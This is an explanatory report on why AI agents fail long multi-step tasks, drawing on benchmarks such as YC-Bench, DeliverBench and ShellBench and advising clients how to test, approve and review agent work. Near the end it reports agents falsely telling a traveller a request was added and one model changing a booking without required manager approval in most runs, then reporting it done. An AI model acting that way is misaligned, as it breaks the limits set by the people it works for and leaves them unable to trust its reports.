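Long tasks also tend to contain harder steps. A one-minute programming task might be a ten-line function, while an eight-hour one may require specialised knowledge, judgement about design and sensible use of the remaining time. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the length of a task as a rating of its difficulty, and explains METR's data about as well as a constant error rate does. If some steps are much harder than others, improving the hard ones can make an agent more reliable than perfecting the easy ones. Suppose a 69-step job has one step with a 20% chance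 of error and 68 with a 0.1% chance each. The agent completes the job 75% of the time. Making all 68 easy steps perfect would raise this to 80%, but halving the error rate of the hard step would raise it to 84%.

The formula also assumes that every error is fatal. If the agent notices and repairs a share c of its errors, the effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent with 99% accuracy that repairs nine out of ten errors has an even chance of completing 693 steps, compared with 69 without repairs. Repair is possible after a failed copy, which the agent can repeat, but not after it deletes the only good copy of a file.

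### Does leaving the usual path cause failure?

An agent often completes a task on one attempt and fails it on another. To find out why, Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 realistic tasks with tools such as email, calendars and databases. Of the 2,286 model-task combinations with three complete runs, 515 had both successes and failures.

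For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one being scored. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number of different tools in the run and the list combined. If the list has three tools and a run uses two of them plus two others, it scores 2/5, or 0.4.

When a model succeeded in some runs of a task and failed in others, its successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than its failed ones. The difference was close to zero during the first half of the run and became clear only near the end. After an agent used a tool outside the list, it was 22.7 percentage points more likely to choose another tool outside the list next.

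Lee concludes that drifting away from the usual tools causes failure. Lee compares runs of the same model on the same task, so neither the model's general ability nor the task's difficulty can explain why some runs fail and others succeed. The remaining differences come from randomness in the model's output, which Lee argues is unrelated to which runs would have succeeded anyway.

The comparison is good, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. Chance affects everything in a run, not only the choice of tools. Suppose an agent misreads a date, gets empty search results and then tries several unusual tools. The misread date causes both the drift and the failure, so steering the agent back to the usual tools would not help. Lee acknowledges that such a hidden cause is possible. The small difference early in the runs doesn't rule it out, because the score covers only tool names. An agent that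 gives the right tool the wrong date still gets full marks for that step.

Failing can also lower the score directly. One task has a list of three tools, which fetch data, write a file and declare the task finished. In one run, the model GLM-4.6 succeeded in six steps. In a failed run, it took the same first five steps, then fetched a web page in another format and made 32 more calls outside the list. It never wrote the file, so it failed the task and also left one of the listed tools unused.

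The score also doesn't measure the order of actions. In the database move, an agent that deletes the old data before verifying the copy uses the same tools as an agent with a valid plan.

Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs, once they are three quarters finished, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee hasn't tested this, and the estimate assumes that restarted runs would score as well as successful ones and that a higher score causes success. Lee proposes a better test, which is to duplicate a run at that point and steer only one copy back towards the usual tools. Until someone does this, a low score is a better reason to have a person inspect the run than to restart it.

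### YC-Bench: a year of running a company

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can follow a strategy over hundreds of turns. The agent runs a simulated company for a year, starting with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts from six clients and assigns employees to the contracts. It can see only its last 20 turns and the notes it has saved to a file.

Around a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples, so the company will almost certainly miss the deadline and pay a penalty. The agent isn't told which clients these are and has to work it out from its failures.

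Twelve models each ran the company three times. Only five made a profit on average. The table shows six of the twelve.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies in three runs | Notes written per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Over $1 million | 0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | 4.6 |
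| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | 0.4 |

The three models with the most money accepted contracts from dishonest clients at about a quarter of the next best model's rate. They detected the extra work and wrote down which clients to avoid. In two thirds of all runs, the notes listed no clients to avoid. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn and accepted 12 contracts from dishonest clients. All 12 failed, but the model earned enough from other clients to survive.

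He et al. call note-taking the strongest predictor of success, but it was not enough for Sonnet 4.6, which wrote notes almost as often as Opus 4.6. On turn 7 of one run, Sonnet wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline, and a rule to work on one contract at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting them. He et al. present this as a failure to act on correct reasoning. However, every agent's instructions included "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible", which contradicts Sonnet's second rule. The instructions gave Sonnet no reason to skip the deadline check, though. 41% of its failed contracts would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them.

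The early choice of clients had effects that grew over the year, and the companies had begun to diverge after about 60 days. Completing a contract builds trust with that client and slightly lowers trust with the others. High trust can halve the work in later contracts, so the same employees can complete twice as many, which builds trust faster. An agent that spreads its work over many clients never gets this reduction, but its wage bill still rises with every contract it completes. Taking the best-paid contract each day is short-sighted, since dishonest clients also offer high pay.

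Three runs per model are too few for a firm ranking. Opus 4.6 ended one run with $750,000, well below its average, after accepting a contract from a client it had listed as one to avoid. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) used a similar simulation that lasts 500 days and has noisier information. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast the company's cash, but models still struggled to coordinate all parts of the business.

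### Progress notes

A progress note helps only if it is correct and the agent acts on it. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested what happens when the agent's record is wrong. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, numbered 400 records one at a time by adding 1 to its previous number. It made no counting errors in 20 runs. When Serval raised one of its answers by 10, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a program put the correct number in front of every message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

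A note should be short, because extra text can also cause errors. Putting irrelevant text in front of every record made the counter fail in all 20 runs. In a follow-up with such text, 15 of 20 runs had counting errors, but none did when the correct number was also present. Even a relevant list of the record codes the model had already seen caused counting errors in every run.

The program in Serval's experiment had the correct count, but an agent that writes notes from memory may copy its own mistakes into them. For the database move, the harness could take the facts directly from the servers and the clock: "41 of 42 tables verified; 23 of 30 minutes of downtime used; client has not confirmed deletion." The agent would then only have to add what it plans to do next.

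### Starting with a fresh context

A harness can also clear the conversation and let the agent continue from a note. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B executed more steps correctly when it saw only its most recent turns, and that keeping fewer turns worked better. But their task requires remembering only the last total. An agent moving a database also has to remember that it may not delete anything yet, so the note must include the client's rules.

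More history can make an agent perform worse, even when the past matters. *YC-Bench* tested four models with between 20 and 50 turns of history. Three earned the most with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 earned the most with 20. Each earned less with more turns than that.

Zhao found that a fresh start can restore accuracy if it begins from a correct value. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, along with the correct result of step 24, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. The shorter lists and the absence of old reasoning may both have helped. In a real job, a person or a program has to check the intermediate result first, or the agent may start again from an error.

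Clearing the context after a failed action can make an agent more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the conversation showed a failed call and its error message, the probability of choosing that call again from four options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of this increase came from having the call's text available to copy. But deleting the whole attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake.

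Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong eliminated exact repeats and worked better than telling the model not to repeat the call, which didn't help. Larger models may make better use of error messages, but keeping a short description of each failure when clearing a conversation takes little space.

### Intermediate checks

Asking the agent to check its own work is a weak remedy. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. Qwen3's reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

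*LEAD* (2026) reports that isolating each step improved execution more than shortening the context did. Complete isolation makes it hard for a model to notice an earlier mistake, so the method also predicts a few steps ahead and compares overlapping predictions.

Reliable checks reduce the work lost to each error. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and has a 69-step job. If it discovers errors only at the end, it needs an average of two attempts, or 138 steps. If it checks its work every 23 steps, it repeats only the part that failed. Each part succeeds 79% of the time, so the whole job takes about 87 steps on average. This assumes that the agent can undo a failed part.

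An agent can also avoid errors by making fewer decisions. For example, it can write one script to copy all 42 tables instead of choosing which table to copy next 42 times. A faulty script could repeat the same mistake on every table, so the agent should try it on a single table first.

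## Deciding whether to delegate the whole task

The more of a task a client delegates, the more the result depends on the agent's planning. If a client moving a database gives the agent one instruction at a time, the client decides that the backup comes before the copy, and the agent only has to carry out each step. If the client delegates the whole move, the agent also has to order the steps, notice when one has failed, and ask for permission when it's needed.

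*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) shows how much a fixed order can matter. It compares six setups in which a model picks an agent's next action in the simulated households of ALFWorld. A model called JEV completed 70.8% of the tasks where it had to put away two objects in either order, but between 11% and 19% of those where it had to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it in place. All six setups did better on the two-object tasks than on any kind of task with a fixed order, because the models pursued the easier subgoal instead of the one that had to come first. The comparison isn't perfect, since heating something also requires the agent to find and use a microwave.

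### Finding out why a run failed

Suppose the database move ends with a table missing from the new server. At least five different causes could produce this result.

| Cause | What happened | What to supply in a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request | The agent assumed that the client didn't want old tables moved | An exact list of what must move |
| Missing knowledge | The agent didn't know that some tables are stored in a separate archive | That fact |
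| Bad tool use | The agent gave the copy command a wrong option | A command that works |
| Poor planning | The agent put the switch before the verification, so nobody caught the gap in time | The steps in a valid order |
| Poor execution | The agent had a valid plan but skipped table 18 | A program that keeps count |

The agent's log may help narrow down the cause. A better test is to restore the situation just before the first wrong step, supply one item from the last column, and run the agent several times with and without it. If supplying a valid order fixes most of the runs and no other item does, the problem was planning.

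In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) used this approach with programming agents that take over a project partway through. The agents had to work out the current requirements from a long history of requests and then make a change. Across six combinations of model and harness and 37 requested changes, they delivered the complete change in 11 of 222 attempts (4.95%). When Chen supplied the correct requirements, this rose only to 18 (8.11%). The agents' code nearly always built and usually left existing features working, but it passed the tests for the new change only 9% of the time.

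The small gain doesn't mean the agents understood the requirements. None of the six combinations produced a fully correct set. The agents had two problems, and solving only one wasn't enough. Similarly, an agent that fails even with a correct plan may still be bad at planning.

### How far to trust failure labels

Rerunning failures takes time, so researchers often read the logs and assign each failure to a category, though the categories differ between studies. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and sorted more than sixty named types of error into six clusters: tool calls, planning and constraints, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faulty measurement. A single failure can fit several clusters. An agent that forgets the ban on deletion after 200 steps has broken a constraint, lost track during a long task and done something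 unsafe. Albayaydh and colleagues accept that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

Their clusters are more useful for deciding what to try next. If the agent picks the wrong tool or fills in its inputs incorrectly, they suggest improving the tool descriptions. If errors appear only on longer tasks, they suggest changing how the agent manages its context.

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by the ability that broke down: tool use, following instructions, knowledge, handling long contexts, or planning. In one of its tasks, an agent checks equipment requests against departments' budgets and replies to the managers. The small model Gemma 4 26B got 75.0% right, while the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.3%. After an automated search added a step-by-step plan, a shorter list of tools and a program that blocks repeated messages,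 Gemma's accuracy rose to 98.3%.

The three changes were made together, so the result doesn't show how much the plan contributed or whether Gemma's problem was planning. Yang and colleagues also classified the successful changes across seven tasks and three small models. These most often addressed failures to follow instructions and missing knowledge (81% each), followed by tool use (62%) and long contexts (33%). Planning is one of their five categories, but they don't report a figure for it. A written procedure specifies the steps a model should take, their order and the company rules that apply, so the same paragraph could count as a remedy for poor planning, missing knowledge or ignored instructions.

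Planning failures can also be labeled as something else. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test of 12 models on business tasks such as changing a hotel booking. On average, 77.5% of failed runs were classed as "tool usage". That category includes runs in which an action's preconditions didn't hold, or a search found nothing, and the agent never recovered. Acting before the preconditions hold is often an ordering mistake, and carrying on after a failed search is a failure to replan.

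Some recorded failures are grading errors. In *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded a benchmark of everyday tasks, and people re-marked a sample of its verdicts. They agreed with 186 of the 198 passes but only 64 of the 80 fails. Anyone who wants to explain a failure should first check that the grader was right.

For these reasons, a statement such as "30% of failures were planning failures" is of little use unless the researchers explain their categories and how they checked them. Labels are more useful for comparing two versions of one agent, as long as the same people or program label both.

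### Whole projects and their parts

Another way to study planning is to compare how well an agent does part of a project when working through the whole project and when given only that part. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) made this comparison in December. The benchmark has 32 everyday projects from people with varied backgrounds. Agents work in a simulated world with 70 web applications, 194 services that keep track of changes, and environments for running code. Later stages depend on decisions, calculated values and files from earlier ones, and a project can take thousands of steps. An average of 195 criteria per project determine whether the agent left the right records and files behind.

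The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal setup and 38.5% with a full harness. No combination of model and harness completed any of the 32 projects, but this adds little to the subtask results. If each project had only four subtasks and an agent completed each one independently 38.5% of the time, it would finish about 2% of projects, or fewer than one of the 32. Having many criteria also makes a perfect project rare. An agent that met each of 195 criteria independently 99% of the time would meet all of them in 14% of projects.

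Chua then gave agents some of the subtasks in isolation, with identical scoring criteria. The agents did substantially worse on these subtasks within the complete projects than in isolation. This is the most direct evidence on whether an agent that can do the parts can also do the whole. An agent that can book a venue in isolation has the knowledge and tool skills to do so, so a lack of those can't easily explain why it fails to book one while planning a wedding. Most other benchmarks compare long tasks with different, shorter ones, so agents may do worse on the long tasks because they contain harder steps.

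Planning could explain the gap if the agent did things in the wrong order, overlooked what a later stage would need, or spent too much of a shared budget early on. But there are other possible explanations:

- The agent may have inherited a wrong value from an earlier stage. The original error could have been a misread email or a typing mistake.
- A long history can distract a model even if the current step is no harder. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded at 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer interaction history.
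- The agent may run out of time or tool calls before it reaches the last stages.
- An isolated subtask tells the agent what to do now. Within a project, the agent may have to realise that the subtask is due.

The last explanation is partly a planning problem, but the others may not be. An experiment could separate the effects of inherited errors from those of long histories by changing one at a time.

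| | The agent's own earlier files | Correct earlier files |
|---|---|---|
| **Full history** | The ordinary project | Shows the effect of the history |
| **Fresh start** | Shows the effect of inherited errors | Close to the isolated subtask |

If the agent still did badly with correct files and a fresh start, but succeeded once someone told it which subtask came next, the remaining problem would be choosing the next subtask.

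*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) shows what can go wrong between stages of professional work. Its team worked with 13 experts to reconstruct 11 real projects, including a legal contract, an audit and a company refinancing. The projects have 150 subtasks in total, and new material and client feedback arrive along the way. Later subtasks use the files the agent produced earlier, even if those files are faulty.

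The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, averaged 79.8 out of 100 on its subtasks and 65.0 on the final package. It scored at least 90 on half of the subtasks. All seven systems scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than on the subtasks.

This gap is weaker evidence than the one in *HandsOffBench*, because the final package has to meet extra criteria, such as agreement between files. However, the systems generally scored higher on agreement between files (51 to 73) than on the quality of the individual files (38 to 66), so the consistency checks probably didn't cause most of the drop.

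In a review of a company's finances, a client corrected a planned payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2 (in units of 10,000 yuan). The agent wrote the new amount in a change note but left the old one in the table used for the calculations. In an interior design project, the agent recorded that the client wanted a chest of drawers instead of a dressing table, but left the dressing table in its list of current decisions. Both agents had the right information but failed to work out what else it affected. The database move involved the same replanning problem, when a full disk meant going back two steps.

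One agent, Claude Opus 5, did go back to fix an earlier failure. It scored zero on a subtask because it hadn't submitted a workbook of transactions. During the next subtask, it noticed the omission and rebuilt the workbook, with 3,327 rows, so that later work could use it. It then got the highest final score on that project, 84.1. A client who had judged the agent by the failed subtask would have underestimated it.

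### Model or harness?

A client who wants better results can change the model or the harness. *ShellBench* offers the broadest comparison. Its 100 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill, are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, some outdated or contradictory. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety.

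The ShellBench study covered 12 models and 53,100 runs when it came out in November (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). By December, it had grown to 19 models and 84,600 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in both versions, at 62.5%. The December version compares 18 of the models in five harnesses. The median gaps below are in percentage points.

| Gap | All 18 models | Five best models |
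|---|---|---|
| Between the best and worst model in the same harness | 47.9 | 7.9 |
| Between the best and worst harness for the same model | 8.3 | 9.6 |

Replacing a weak model with a strong one therefore makes far more difference than changing its harness. Among the best models, the harness matters about as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed 65.3% of runs in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. Koc and colleagues warn against treating this as a general rule, because the five best models were picked by their scores, which guarantees that those scores are close together. Changing the harness also changes the instructions, the tools and the software that runs them, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

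*DeliverBench* ran each model in only one harness, so it can't measure the harness's effect. Three of the models ran in Claude Code, so their scores can be compared. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.0 on final packages, about 20 points more than GLM 5.2. In *HandsOffBench*, a full harness raised the strongest model's share of completed subtasks by 7 points.

A model can perform much better in a harness designed for one recurring job than in a general one. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B averaged 31.4% across seven business tasks in a general harness and 80.2% in harnesses tailored to each task. The advantage shrank when the jobs varied, with accuracy in a controlled comparison falling from 89.1% on the most uniform version of the tasks to 68.0% on the most varied. The weakest of the three models reached only 25.0% even with tailored harnesses. A company that processes the same kind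 of refund every day should therefore invest in the harness, while someone who delegates a different project each week will get more from a better model.

None of these scores measures planning alone. In one *ShellBench* task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that supported its choice. It picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs but met every criterion in only 220. In 518 runs, its only fault was not naming all the required files. In another task, 646 of 846 runs failed a criterion because the plan didn't account for picking up a child from school. This looks more like a planning failure, though the agent may have missed the relevant message.

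### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon, from the previous section, summarizes an agent's abilities as the length of task, in expert working time, that it completes half the time. The tasks come mainly from software. In METR's 2025 study, models completed almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that took more than four hours. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have grown eightfold between March 2025, when the study was published, and December 2026, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to today's best models.

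The horizon measures much more than planning. A task may take an expert four hours because its steps must fit together in a complicated way, or because it involves reading 300 pages or finding an obscure bug. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes human time as a measure of how demanding a task is. Albayaydh and colleagues report that METR attributes the growth of the horizon mainly to better reliability and recovery from errors.

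Counting an agent's steps doesn't isolate planning either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a run may be long only because the agent kept failing. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) notes that benchmarks usually report length as the time an expert would need or as the number of steps. Order matters when steps depend on earlier ones, and neither measure shows how many do.

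A client also usually wants a better than 50% chance of success. Ord's revised formula from the previous section, with k = 0.6, gives a 90% chance only for tasks about 1/23 as long as the horizon. An agent with a four-hour horizon would reach 90% on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. The value of k comes from earlier agents, so this is only a rough guide.

### Delegating, approving or reviewing

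A client can hand over the whole job, approve the plan before the agent starts, or review the work after each stage. *Work Agents* (2026) describes a stage as a group of actions around an output or decision that later work needs. The handover between stages suits a review because it can be used to confirm an input or authorise further work.

Suppose a job has eight stages and the agent completes each correctly 90% of the time. If one failure ruins the job, the agent completes it 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. If a reviewer catches and repairs 80% of failures, the chance that a stage ends correctly rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 98%, and the agent completes the job 0.98⁸ = 85% of the time.

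Reviewing the plan before approving it can prevent only failures that are visible in the plan. If 30% of failures are visible there and the client catches 80% of those, the success rate of each stage rises from 90% to 92.4%.

| Arrangement | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| Delegate everything | 43% |
| Approve the plan first | 53% |
| Review four of the eight stages | 61% |
| Review all eight stages | 85% |

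These calculations assume that stages fail independently, that the reviewer never rejects good work, and that every failure the reviewer catches is repairable. Real failures often have a common cause. If the agent misreads the request at the start, all eight stages may be wrong in the same way, and a reviewer who shares the misunderstanding will approve each one. The result also depends heavily on how many failures the reviewer catches. Catching only half of them raises the job's success rate to 66%, not 85%.

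A single review at the end would also give 85% if the reviewer still caught and repaired four failures in five. Reviewing each stage is better when faults are harder to find later, when other work would be built on them, or when a stage does something permanent. In the database move, only a review before the deletion can save the data.

Stage reviews also take the most time. If each review takes 10 minutes and each repair 30, the client spends 80 minutes on reviews and, on average, 19 on repairs. A client who could do the whole job in 90 minutes would save time by doing it themselves. Wrong rejections add to the time. The language model that graded *ShellBench* marked as failed 8% of the criteria that people marked as passed. A reviewer that rejected good stages at that rate would cause about 0.6 unnecessary repairs per job, almost as many as the necessary ones.

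Approving a plan takes only one reading. For the database move, that reading would show that a deletion comes before the verification, but not that the new server's disk is too small. It also can't account for information that arrives later. In *DeliverBench*, 64% of the input files arrived after the project had begun, so a client who approved a plan on the first day would have done so without seeing most of them. The client should at least see the plan again whenever a change affects the cost, the deadline or a step that can't be undone.

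Delegating the whole task makes sense when the client can quickly check the result and undo it, as with a draft itinerary. When the agent can spend money or delete data, the client can approve the plan, leave the reversible steps to the agent, and review the work just before each irreversible one.

### Testing an agent on one's own task

Benchmarks can help a client choose which agents to try, but the client's task may be easier or harder than the benchmark tasks. The following test works best for a recurring job.

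1. **Write down the correct result in advance.** Pick a job someone has already done. List the records that should exist at the end, the records that must stay the same, and the actions that need approval.
2. **Make a safe copy.** Use test accounts and copied data, and restore the same starting point before every run. Otherwise, an earlier run may have left behind something that helps or hinders the next one.
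3. **Run the job about 20 times.** Keep the model, harness and settings the same. Count runs that failed because a server was down separately from the agent's own failures, as Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* recommends for such tests.
4. **Inspect the records and the log.** Don't rely on the agent's summary.
5. **Change the job.** Make one version impossible, block a tool in another, and have the client correct a figure halfway through a third. Check whether the agent reports the problem and updates everything the correction affects.
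6. **Look for the cause of each failure.** Go back to the first wrong step and supply the missing fact, a working command or a valid order, one at a time.

An agent needs to be tested on a task repeatedly, because a single success is weak evidence that it will succeed again. Microsoft ran each of its 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-5.4 passed 65% of all runs and solved 91% of the tasks at least once, but it passed all 20 runs on only 25% of them. Models with similar averages can also differ in consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 both passed about 38% of runs, but Opus passed all 20 runs on 14% of tasks and Kimi on 3%. Kimi solved more tasks at least once, so a client who can recognise a good result and discard the bad ones might prefer it, but one who needs the same job done correctly every day should prefer Opus.

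Even 20 successes in a row leave some doubt, because an agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence takes 59 successes in a row. If one failure would be very damaging, the client should keep a review before the steps that can't be undone, however well the test goes.

The records and the log reveal different failures. In an example from Microsoft, an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the final record showed that the booking's special-requests field was still empty. In another test, company policy required a manager's approval before an agent changed a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports that Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs, refunded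 the difference and told the traveller it was done. The booking then showed the room the traveller had asked for, so a client would have to check the log for the approval to notice the violation.

A new model or harness can fail in different places, so the client should repeat the test after every update. The saved copy and the list of correct records make repeat tests much quicker.
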